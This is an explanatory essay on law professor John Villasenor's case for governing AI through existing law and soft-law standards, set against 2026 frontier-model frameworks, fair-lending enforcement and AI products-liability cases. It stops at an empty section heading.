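# John Villasenor on soft law, regulatory restraint and how to govern AI

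## What does John Villasenor think should govern AI?

John Villasenor is a professor of engineering, law and public policy at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who has written about the law of driverless cars and artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2014. He thinks existing law should govern AI first. When someone does harm with AI, courts and agencies should apply the statutes and doctrines they already have, as they would with any other tool. For most uses of AI, further guidance should come from soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct and similar frameworks that no government directly enforces. New regulation written for AI is his last choice, which he would reserve for uses where a failure can kill people, such as driverless cars, and for harms that existing law turns out not to cover.

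That order comes from comparing texts from different years. Villasenor puts existing law first most clearly in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (2025), his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, where he asked lawmakers to "limit new AI regulation to AI-driven harms" that existing law does not already address. His preference for soft law comes from *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He expected government regulation to matter for "a small subset of applications" and soft law to guide the many lower-stakes uses. The 2025 testimony does not mention soft law, so it is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that he ranks it where he did in 2020.

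The two texts also give different grounds for new rules. In 2020 the ground is high stakes, and in 2025 it is a gap in existing law. Driverless cars can meet the first without meeting the second, because a failure can kill, yet Villasenor holds that the law on defective products already covers the accidents. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that a lawsuit compensates people after a crash, while a safety rule can prevent one. In 2020 he assigned accident avoidance to the US Department of Transportation. But he has not fully explained how the two grounds relate, which matters a good deal when someone proposes a particular law.

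Villasenor holds appointments at UCLA in electrical engineering, law, public policy and management, and he founded and co-directs the university's Institute for Technology, Law, and Policy. Brookings lists him as a nonresident senior fellow, an outside scholar who writes for the institution, and he was still doing so in September 2026. His listed fields include communications, networks and circuit design, which helps explain why he so readily brings up Wi-Fi and Bluetooth when writing about regulation. Brookings discloses in both his 2019 and 2020 papers that Microsoft supports the AI initiative that published them. In the 2020 paper it also discloses general support from Google and IBM, and it states that no donation influenced the findings. Villasenor told the House subcommittee that the views in his testimony were his own.

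### The basic terms

Hard law means statutes, regulations and court rulings that a government can enforce. A speed limit is hard law because the government can fine drivers who break it.

Villasenor takes his definition of soft law from Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, who uses the term for frameworks that "set forth substantive expectations but are not directly enforceable by government". These include professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and best practices. Wi-Fi is one example. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, developed the technical standards, and an industry group, the Wi-Fi Alliance, certifies products that meet agreed requirements and lets them carry its logo. Ignoring the standards is not illegal, but a manufacturer that does so ends up with a router that few people can use.

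Marchant defines soft law by its lack of enforcement, so a government can write it too. Villasenor's examples include non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and even explanatory blog posts and tweets from federal agencies. Others use the term more narrowly. In his separately signed part of Sundar, Schmit and Villasenor's three-part article *Audits, ‘soft laws’ and ‘automation bias’* (2023), Cason Schmit, a public health scholar at Texas A&M University, describes soft law as rules that a private organisation sets for members of an industry. If Villasenor's preference for soft law is read in Marchant's sense, it leaves room for agencies to say what they expect of companies, as long as they do not back those expectations with penalties.

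AI-specific regulation means rules written specifically for AI. An example would be a duty to tell consumers when AI produced the picture or text they are seeing, which Nicol Turner Lee, director of the Center for Technology Innovation at Brookings, recommended in Brookings' *Around the halls what should the regulation of generative AI look like* (2023). General laws can also apply to AI without mentioning it. The Fair Housing Act, a federal law against housing discrimination, forbids a bank to turn down mortgage applicants because of their race, whether a loan officer or an algorithm makes the decision. Villasenor used this example in 2023 and again in 2025.

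Products liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective or misdescribed products. If a faulty new toaster sets fire to a kitchen, the owner can sue. Villasenor explains in his 2019 paper, *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, that the field combines tort law, which lets an injured person claim damages for a civil wrong such as carelessness, with contract law, which holds sellers to their warranties. In the United States, state courts and legislatures are mainly responsible for this law, so the rules can vary by state.

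Under federal preemption, federal law displaces state law. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that this happens when the two conflict or when Congress means to regulate a field alone. LawAI, a research organisation that works on AI and law, gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which overrode state laws on airlines' rates, routes and services, so a state legislature cannot cap the price of a plane ticket.

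Congress considered preempting state AI laws in 2025, when a large budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that specifically target AI. The Senate struck the ban on July 1, 2025, according to Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026). Because the ban concerned laws aimed at AI, it would probably have left ordinary products liability law in place. State courts could have continued to hear claims about defective chatbots even if the state could not enforce a statute on chatbots.

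In written testimony less than two months before the Senate's vote, Villasenor took no side on the ban. He warned against overly expansive disclosure rules from both federal and state governments, which leaves open who should write the rules. In 2019, he had raised the problem of differences between states in products liability. He suggested that the American Law Institute, a private organisation that drafts model legal principles, or a similar body could publish principles or model legislation on AI liability. States could voluntarily draw on this soft law when making their own binding law. This falls short of asking Congress to override the states, so it is not evidence that he supported the 2025 ban.

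### His main texts

Villasenor's writing on the subject runs from a single product, the driverless car, to AI in general.

- April 24, 2014: *Products Liability and Driverless Cars*, a Brookings paper, sets out what Brookings' *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* summarises as the case for letting courts deal with these vehicles under existing products liability standards.
- 2019: In *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, he extends the argument to AI generally and holds that companies must answer for their AI products even when those products change after sale in ways the makers did not foresee.
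- 2020: In *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, he argues that soft law suits most uses of AI, that regulation suits a few high-stakes ones, and that the two usually work together.
- April 3, 2023: In his part of the article with Sundar and Schmit, he proposes four questions for anyone drafting AI rules, about whether new rules are necessary, the risk of regulating from a snapshot of a changing technology, unintended consequences, and the economic and geopolitical effects.
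- 2024: In a law journal article, *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency*, he argues that a company can hold a trade secret (valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret) in an algorithm it cannot explain, and he looks for ways to meet disclosure duties without giving such secrets away.
- May 7, 2025: In his House testimony, he defends trade secrets as a pillar of American leadership in AI, warns against broad reporting and transparency rules, and asks Congress to confine new AI regulation to harms that existing law misses.
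- September 23, 2026: He is one of nineteen authors of Klein, Kerry and colleagues' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, a collection in which scholars from across Brookings address the risks of AI and the regulation needed to prevent them.

The testimony remains his fullest recent statement on regulation. It is thirteen pages long, while the 2026 collection has nineteen authors and a total reading time of 31 minutes, according to Brookings, so each author has very little room. The collection's title also doesn't show what any individual author thinks. Villasenor addressed the question in that title in 2025, when he told the subcommittee that he disagreed with the premise that AI is an existential threat to humanity.

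Villasenor's emphasis shifted between 2019 and 2025. In 2019 he was mostly concerned with how an injured person gets a remedy, and was fairly hard on companies that might try to blame the algorithm. In 2020 he presented regulation and soft law as partners, and was content for regulation to settle higher-level matters "such as the need for transparency". By 2025 he was mostly warning about the potential downsides of new rules, including transparency rules.

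Some of that shift may come from the occasion. The hearing was about trade secrets and foreign espionage, according to its official record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), and a witness tends to discuss what the committee has asked about. He also kept his earlier themes. In the testimony he still sees a role for transparency, provided companies can comply without putting their secrets at risk, and he insists that trade secrets must not become "a shield to sidestep liability".

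### Where he stands among others

Some writers want considerably more new law than Villasenor does. Beier and MacCarthy, in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026), call for swift action by Congress, and Tom Wheeler, a visiting fellow at Brookings, proposed in 2023 that a federal agency approve and enforce standards of behaviour for AI. Others want almost no new rules for now. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued to a congressional working group for a pause on AI regulation while lawmakers learn more about the technology.

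Villasenor and Wheeler both think that traditional agencies move too slowly for AI, and both take the way companies write technical standards as their model. In Wheeler's scheme, a dedicated agency would work out a standard with companies and civil society, and would then have the power to enforce it. Villasenor would generally leave such a standard unenforced while the technology is changing, though he allows that soft law can later shape hard law once it has been shown to work. So for many uses of AI, they disagree mainly about when enforcement should begin and whether it needs a dedicated agency.

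MacCarthy also partly agrees with Villasenor. In his own 2023 contribution to the Brookings discussion, MacCarthy put enforcing current law ahead of passing any new statute. But he warned that current law "will be a dead letter" unless agencies have the money and technical staff to bring AI cases. He then asked Congress to consider new duties on transparency and risk assessment, similar to those in the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. Villasenor wants proof of a gap in current law before Congress goes that far.

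Villasenor's tone in 2025 is closer to Thierer's. He told the subcommittee that he rejected "an extensive new regulatory regime" meant to slow AI down to the speed of policymakers, and he warned that rival countries would not restrain themselves in the same way. But a moratorium would delay new AI rules whatever harms emerged in the meantime, while Villasenor would have lawmakers examine each harm as it appears and ask whether existing law covers it. If it does not, he accepts that they should consider new measures, drafted to avoid collateral damage.

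## Why does he favour soft law for most uses of AI?

Villasenor favours soft law mainly because he thinks most uses of AI change too quickly for legislatures and agencies to write good rules about them. He thinks standards and codes of conduct can keep up better. He made this case in his 2020 Brookings paper, when leaders of Google, Microsoft and Tesla were all calling for more regulation of AI. He agreed that AI needed some regulation and accepted that companies would have incentives that conflict with the good of society. He counted biased algorithms, privacy violations and injuries from faulty vehicle software among the risks. But he rejected the idea that regulation should be the only tool.

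### The arguments in the 2020 paper

The pacing problem arises when a technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can make rules. A US agency often needs more than a year to finalise a proposed rule, and Congress takes years to legislate, while Villasenor saw AI "changing by the month". To support this, he noted that American AI companies raised about $18.5 billion in 2019 and that the federal government put nearly $1 billion into non-defence AI research in its 2020 fiscal year.

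Events in 2026 support his point more directly than spending does, since an industry can spend a lot and improve slowly. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, sets out the dates in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In April the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. By late June its rival OpenAI had a new model whose release the US government also wanted to limit. An agency that had started writing a rule about Mythos in April would probably still have been drafting it.

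Villasenor also thinks AI is too widespread for government to supervise in detail. Hospitals, banks, schools and courts all use it for different purposes, and he argued that asking agencies to cover every use would make no sense "financially, logistically, or in terms of staffing". This is a good argument against having one regulator write detailed rules for everything, but a much weaker one against a rule for a single use. An agency that already supervises banks can write a rule on AI in lending without considering hospitals.

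Villasenor also argues that standards are easier to update than statutes. A statute stays unchanged until a legislature finds the time and votes to amend it, while the engineers who maintain a technical standard can issue a new version when the technology improves. He notes that these engineers usually write standards to promote innovation in their industry.

The last argument is that soft law can work across borders more easily than legislation. A law applies only within the jurisdiction of the government that made it, and a government that tries to regulate conduct abroad invites a dispute over its authority. International standards avoid this, since a company in Japan can follow one without submitting to any foreign government. Villasenor cites Peter Cihon, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who argued in 2019 that existing international standards bodies could support the global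 governance of AI. But standards avoid disputes over authority only because they are voluntary, so they will have most influence abroad where companies have another reason to comply, such as customers who insist on it.

### Three kinds of soft law

Villasenor sorts AI soft law into principles, governance frameworks and technical standards. Principles set out high-level goals. His example is the Asilomar AI Principles, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute addressed AI ethics and the funding of AI research.

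Governance frameworks give organisations more detailed guidance. In early 2019, Singapore's government released its Model AI Governance Framework, a "ready-to-use tool" for organisations that deploy AI at scale, and updated it a year later. It covers internal governance, how much humans should take part in decisions that AI supports, operations management, and communication with the people affected.

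Technical standards are the most detailed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are 164 national standards bodies, and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission, were preparing a set of AI standards. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was working on others, including one on the transparency of autonomous systems and one on how to certify that a system meets requirements on accountability and bias.

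Detailed soft law makes it easier to tell whether a company has complied. Almost any company can claim to honour a principle of fairness, but if a standard includes a test, outsiders can check the result. This matters for Villasenor's argument because his most successful example, Wi-Fi, is a technical standard, and in 2020 ISO and IEEE were still writing the AI standards he cites.

### How an industry standard shaped a federal rule

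The IEEE has issued faster versions of its Wi-Fi standards, formally called 802.11, for decades. One of these, 802.11ax, is better known as Wi-Fi 6. Wireless devices also need radio frequencies, and using them in the United States requires permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In April 2020 the FCC voted unanimously to open the 6 GHz band, 1,200 megahertz of spectrum, to devices that need no licence. Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, said Wi-Fi 6 could not reach its full potential without more spectrum.

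So the standard came first, and the government then changed a binding rule to accommodate it. Villasenor thinks AI governance should follow the same order. Soft law should guide a technology while it develops, and lawmakers can draw on that soft law once the technology is proven. If they write requirements for a particular technology too early, they may lock in something a better product is about to replace.

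The example supports part of his argument. The FCC helped companies that already wanted to use Wi-Fi 6, but it did not make the standard compulsory, so we can learn little from the case about when a voluntary safety standard should become a legal duty. Router makers also had a strong commercial reason to comply. By contrast, an AI company that skips a safety test may release its product sooner, and the product may work just as well for its customers, while other people bear the risk. Villasenor describes this conflict between corporate and social interests at the start of the paper.

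### When regulation fits better

Villasenor says regulation suits an AI application better than soft law when failures would seriously harm people and the product develops no faster than Congress and agencies can make rules.

Driverless cars are his example of a good fit for regulation, because a software failure can kill someone and vehicles take long enough to develop that rule-makers have time to act. Cars can also exchange information wirelessly to avoid collisions and keep traffic moving. He would have the Department of Transportation regulate the core safety questions but leave the protocols for exchanging these messages to soft law.

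His contrasting example is AI that helps counter online disinformation. These tools are purely software, and he thinks the field changes too fast for rules about specific technologies. An agency could spend two years on a rule about one detection method and publish it after the people spreading falsehoods had changed their methods. He would use regulation for broader matters, such as whether companies must be transparent, and let experts from companies, universities and government work out the standards.

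Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can meet one of Villasenor's two conditions for regulation without meeting the other. A model that can break into computer networks could do great harm, which favours regulation, but developers replace these models within months, which favours soft law. The 2020 paper does not discuss frontier models. Villasenor requires both conditions, so on a literal reading soft law would govern them. Yet he also writes that government regulation "will play an important role" where the potential harms are particularly acute.

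The most likely way to reconcile the two is the division he proposed for disinformation. A statute would impose a few general duties, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and disclosing the results, while technical standards would set out how to test and would change as the models do. This is an inference from his 2020 proposal, and it fits less well with his 2025 testimony, in which he warned against broad transparency rules.

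Giving speed the same weight in every case is also a problem. Waiting for a technology to settle does little harm when the stakes are low, and a premature rule may well do more harm than the delay. But serious damage can come before the technology settles when the stakes are high. An outdated rule might still be better than none, and Villasenor's test includes no way to compare the two.

### Objections and replies

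The most obvious objection to soft law is that nobody has to obey it. Marchant, whose definition Villasenor uses and who commented on his paper, accepts this. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a colleague at Arizona State University, report the results of a large survey in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, where they call the lack of enforcement soft law's main weakness.

Gutierrez and Marchant carried out a scoping review, a broad search that aims to map a field. They found 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, and labelled them using up to 107 variables and themes. About 90% appeared between 2017 and 2019. Public bodies created 36% of the programmes, and alliances of government, companies and nonprofits created another 21%.

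About 30% of the programmes, or roughly 190, publicly mentioned "enforcement or implementation mechanisms". This category includes internal committees, indicators and procedures as well as checks by outsiders, and the published summary gives no separate figure for enforcement. The share of programmes with real consequences for a company breaking its commitments is therefore probably well below 30%. The survey also recorded what the programmes contained, not whether anyone complied.

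Gutierrez and Marchant reply that soft law works when people have a reason to follow it, so those who write it should include incentives and ways of carrying it out. This is sensible advice, but by their own count about 70% of programmes did not publicly mention any such mechanism. Where incentives fail, an injured person may still be able to sue under products liability law. This is one reason Villasenor can accept weak enforcement more easily than his critics can.

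A second objection is that there is too much soft law and that it conflicts. By June 2020 the research group AlgorithmWatch had listed more than 150 AI frameworks and guidelines, so a company can easily pick an undemanding one. Villasenor reports that Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed addressing this with an international coordinating committee, outside government, with members from governments, industry, nonprofits and think tanks. It could point out contradictions and recommend fixes. But such a committee would itself be soft law and could not force anyone to withdraw a framework.

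Villasenor himself raises the third objection, that standards "can take years to develop" and so are not always faster than legislation. He answers that engineers can revise them relatively quickly once they exist, as they did with Wi-Fi. This is a good answer for revisions, but a new kind of AI needs a first standard, which can still take years.

### Executive Order 14409

In 2026 the US government tried soft law on frontier models, the case that Villasenor's test leaves open. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing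 the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It can also help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

The order does not let officials compel any of this, and its section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, Trump could not lawfully have imposed one anyway without a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

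The White House finished the framework in early August, roughly on schedule. Two months is far quicker than ordinary rulemaking, which supports Villasenor's argument about speed. But officials did not publish the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the White House meetings, reports that it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves. It also does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. For the review period, it calls for limits on employees' access to the model, high-security storage and detailed logs of who accesses it.

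Companies that the White House did not invite had to guess at the document's contents. In 2020 Villasenor proposed soft law developed with input from companies, civil society groups, academics and governments. A document that most of them cannot read falls well short of that. Secrecy also weakens the incentive to comply, since customers and journalists cannot criticise a company for breaking terms they have never seen.

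The public evidence on compliance mostly shows which companies agreed to take part. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had reached testing agreements with the government by May, adding to older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta held out longer, and in June the White House publicly urged it to join (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting on August 4, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, accepted the new framework. By September federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the secrecy around the framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that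 outsiders did not know which models it covered. That makes it very hard for them to judge whether companies have kept to it.

Some critics doubt that the programme is voluntary. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release. The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes a de facto licensing system.

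Altman's comment shows that the request changed what OpenAI did. It is harder to establish that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic, since the evidence is mainly the sequence of events, and all of this took place before the framework was finished. But if the critics are right, soft law worked here because of the threat of hard law. Villasenor's 2020 and 2025 texts predate the order. He could reasonably accept soft and hard law working together, since he thinks they usually do. But the episode would be much weaker evidence that soft law can work without that threat.

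At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a second voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with the White House. They promised stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but found that other questions remained open. Unlike the August framework, the commitment is public, and it includes outside audits, the sort of mechanism that most programmes in the Brookings survey did not mention. Its effect will depend largely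 on who the auditors are and whether they publish their findings.

The executive order could still lead to binding rules, much as Wi-Fi 6 led to a new rule on spectrum. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities to build on. If the tests work, Congress could then require them, which is the sequence Villasenor recommends. But the benchmark for frontier models is classified, so most of the outside experts Villasenor wanted to involve cannot find out whether it works. With Wi-Fi, engineers everywhere could read the 802.11 standard and see how well it performed before the FCC acted.

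## How far can existing law deal with harm caused by AI?

Villasenor thinks existing law can deal with most of the harm that AI causes. In his 2025 testimony he asked Congress to regulate only AI-driven harms that general law does not already address, and to avoid collateral damage even then. He compared AI to the internet, arguing that although criminals use the internet, the federal government would have done far more harm than good by deliberately slowing its growth in the mid-1990s.

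Anyone who wants a new AI law therefore first has to find a harm that existing law does not address. How often they find one depends on what "address" means. For example, a statute can forbid conduct that no agency investigates, and a court can award damages years after the injury. Villasenor does not say in his testimony whether existing law addresses the harm in such cases.

### The bank that discriminates

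The Fair Housing Act covers Villasenor's example of a bank whose AI discriminates in home loans. The Act applies to lending as well as sales and rentals, and it bans discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enforces the Act, and in 2024 it told landlords, screening companies and advertisers that the Act applied when they used algorithms.

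The example is easy if the bank sets out to reject Black applicants and configures its software to do so. It is harder if the software never sees anyone's race but learns that borrowers from certain zip codes default more often, and so rejects far more Black applicants than white ones. Because nobody at the bank intended this, the applicants would probably have to rely on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful because of its unjustified effects on a group, whatever the motive. Villasenor does not say which kind of discrimination he has in mind.

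The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The federal government has since turned against the theory. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it wherever possible. That September HUD told its staff to prioritise cases with strong evidence of intentional discrimination and not to use disparate impact at all, according to the National Association of Realtors' *HUD Withdraws Fair Housing Guidance Documents*. In January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting its regulations on discriminatory effects and leaving the question to the courts, and a supplementary notice in August (HUD, 2026) still described the deletion as a proposal. HUD argues that liability for unequal outcomes pushes organisations to treat people differently by race to even out those outcomes.

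HUD also says that deleting the regulations would not affect anyone's rights, and a rejected applicant could indeed still sue under the 2015 ruling. But she would have to do it without federal investigators, and if she knows only that the bank turned her down, she would struggle to show how its software treated other applicants.

Private groups handle many of these complaints, and they have lost capacity. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an advocacy coalition whose members depend partly on federal grants, reports in its *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) that local groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. NFHA attributes temporary closures and widespread service cuts to the administration's attempts to withdraw funding. HUD says it cut its backlog by 27% and sped up investigations, according to McNamara (2026) in *HUD settles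 fair housing cases, reduces Biden backlog*. Both accounts can be true, since an agency can work faster on the cases it takes while declining a whole category of others.

A second statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers all kinds of lending, including car loans and credit cards, which the Fair Housing Act does not cover. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in effect since July 21, 2026, states that the credit statute does not allow disparate-impact claims. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), thinks it unclear whether courts will agree. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued the bureau over the rule on October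 29, so courts may soon have to decide.

Some states are trying to fill the gap. Fourteen attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights law in housing and lending, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. State agencies that take HUD's money have less freedom, because HUD guidance bars them from pursuing disparate-impact claims. American Banker's *Democratic AGs sue HUD over fair housing guidance* describes the guidance and a lawsuit challenging it.

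In 2023 MacCarthy worried that agencies would lack money and staff. In 2026 the larger obstacle is that federal agencies do not want to bring these cases. Villasenor could fairly reply that a new federal statute on AI lending would not help, since the same officials would be in charge of enforcing it. That reply does not apply to a state statute, which the state's attorney general could enforce. But if a harm counts as addressed whenever some law forbids it, Villasenor's rule would stand in the way of that statute, however few cases anyone brought.

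### The AI that reads MRI scans

Villasenor relies on products liability for physical injuries and property damage. His 2019 Brookings paper works through an example in which a company makes an AI system that looks for abnormalities in MRI images and sells it to doctors as a way to read scans more efficiently.

Suppose the system is reliable on sharp images but not on low-resolution ones, and the maker never tells customers what resolution they need. A doctor uses a low-resolution scan and the patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The patient could claim negligence, because the maker should have foreseen that doctors would use such scans. The patient could also claim failure to warn, because a line in the manual might have prevented the mistake.

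Suppose the system learns from thousands of scans and becomes better at finding some abnormalities but much worse at finding others. A patient whose condition it now misses could allege a design defect, arguing that the original designers could and should have built it so that it didn't trade one kind of accuracy for another.

In another variation, the maker tells customers that the system will also learn from radiologists who independently review a random sample of the images. The maker accidentally leaves this feature out, so the system improves more slowly than it would have. A patient harmed as a result might claim misrepresentation, because the maker described a product it did not sell, and a manufacturing defect, because the product departed from its own design. Untrue sales assurances could also breach a warranty under the Uniform Commercial Code, the standard body of American sales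 law.

Patients will often not know which of these things went wrong. Villasenor points to strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to show where in design or manufacturing the defect arose. This may help less than he suggests. Catherine Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that most courts now judge designs by a risk-utility test and warnings by whether they were reasonable, and both tests are close to negligence. Strict liability now applies mainly to manufacturing defects, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode, whereas most of what goes wrong with the MRI system involves design or warnings.

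### Who takes the blame

Villasenor expects AI companies to argue that their product was sound when they sold it and that something else caused the later fault. He does not think they should be able to blame the algorithm. A company that sells a system that learns will advertise that ability and charge for it. The company cannot know exactly how the system will change, but it knows that the system will change, and if it profits from those changes it should also bear the losses.

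He also thinks a company usually can't avoid responsibility by blaming the data. It has to anticipate the data its system will receive in ordinary use and build in guardrails. If many hospitals have old scanners, the maker of an MRI system should plan for grainy images. He allows a possible exception for sabotage, where someone deliberately feeds a system data to make it fail. Even then, the company may share the blame if it could have foreseen the attack and made the system more resilient.

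Users are responsible when they do something clearly inappropriate, like a driver going twice the speed limit, but not when they use the system in a foreseeable way and inadvertently teach it something harmful. Among suppliers, responsibility depends on the facts and on their contracts. The company that sold the MRI system may have bought its software from a second company, which licensed parts of it from a third. A court would have to trace the fault through the code and then determine who had agreed to cover whose losses.

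California has since put part of this into a statute. Assembly Bill 316 prohibits defendants from pleading that the AI acted autonomously, as Ketan Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statute has few unwanted side effects, and it settles a point that California's courts could otherwise have argued over for years. Someone who applied Villasenor's 2025 rule strictly might still call it unnecessary, since he expected this defence to fail under ordinary law.

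### Judging a design that keeps changing

Under the risk-utility test, a jury considers whether a safer design was available that would not have made the product less useful or unnecessarily expensive. With a toaster, the jury can compare the design the company sold with one it could have sold. But a system that learns keeps changing its own design after the sale. Villasenor would therefore apply the test both to the parts that people designed and to the system's later changes, including the alternatives it had when it updated itself. He leaves open how this would work in practice.

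In the MRI case, a jury might ask whether the designers could have made the system test every update on old scans and discard any that made it worse at spotting a particular disease. Expert witnesses could answer that much as they do for other products. Establishing which other updates the system could have made on the day it went wrong would be far harder, because someone would have to reconstruct its state at that moment, and the records needed may not exist. The problem mostly disappears when the developer writes and releases each update itself, because the jury can then examine a decision that people made.

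Existing doctrine gives Villasenor some support here. Sharkey points out that manufacturers already have duties after a sale, including a duty to warn of substantial risks that they discover or should have discovered. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, the Supreme Court held that the maker of a turbine could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that another company added later. She argues by analogy that the developer of an image generator might have to act if it learned that people were retraining the generator to make sexual images of children.

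### Are courts any faster than legislatures?

Villasenor leaves most of this law to state courts and legislatures. He concedes that it will take "many years" to develop and that some courts will get cases wrong. The delay sounds a lot like the pacing problem, his main complaint about regulation.

Courts have an advantage over agencies in that a judge can apply negligence law to a new product on the day it goes on sale, whereas an agency may first have to write a rule. But companies learn what the law requires of them mainly from decided cases, and those come slowly. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after he used a chatbot. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it along with four related cases. The settlement may well have been the best outcome for the families, but it meant that no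 appeals court would use their cases to decide what a chatbot's maker owes its users. Other suits may reach an appeals court, and Ramakrishnan lists seven filed against OpenAI on a single day in November 2025.

The delay matters less for broad principles than for technical rules. A ruling that developers must warn users about known dangers would still be useful after the chatbot in the case was retired, but a ruling on whether one model's safety filter was adequate might not be.

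The American Law Institute has since taken up the idea of model principles on AI liability, which Villasenor suggested in 2019. Its council approved the project five years later, as *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced. Mark Geistfeld of New York University, who leads the project with Ramakrishnan, said there was not yet enough case law to restate, so they would derive principles from the common law instead. The *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* were still in draft in June 2026, when advisers and members were due to discuss them.

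The project also addresses fewer kinds of harm than Villasenor does. According to the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, it covers bodily injury and property damage but leaves out defamation, privacy and copyright. It could help with the MRI system, but it would not help someone refused a mortgage by a biased algorithm.

### Is AI software a product?

Products liability applies only to products, and the 2019 paper largely assumes that AI systems qualify. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, an injured person generally has to prove negligence.

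The closest rulings concern social media, where Sharkey describes two California courts reaching opposite results. A state court held that platforms were not products, partly because each user has a different experience and products liability assumes "a static thing". A federal court compared individual features, such as endless feeds and the lack of limits on screen time, with tangible products and let the claims proceed. The state court's reasoning would weaken Villasenor's argument, which concerns products that change.

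Sharkey would have courts decide whether software is a product by asking whether a company mass-produces it and exposes many people to the same danger, rather than whether it is tangible. On this view ChatGPT is a product, because everyone gets the same underlying system, while an AI agent trained on one law firm's files looks more like a service. This approach seems better because it follows the reasons courts developed strict liability. The court in *Garcia* was, in Ramakrishnan's account, the first to rule on AI models, and it was willing to treat the chatbot as a product. But this was a trial court's order on a motion to dismiss, and it does not bind the states.

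Congress could settle the matter by passing the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would let people sue AI developers in a federal action modelled on products liability. Villasenor did not discuss the bill in his 2025 testimony. His rule could allow such a bill if state courts decided that software was not a product, because injured people would then lose a remedy he had counted on. Until then, he would more likely tell Congress to wait.

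### What lawsuits can and cannot do

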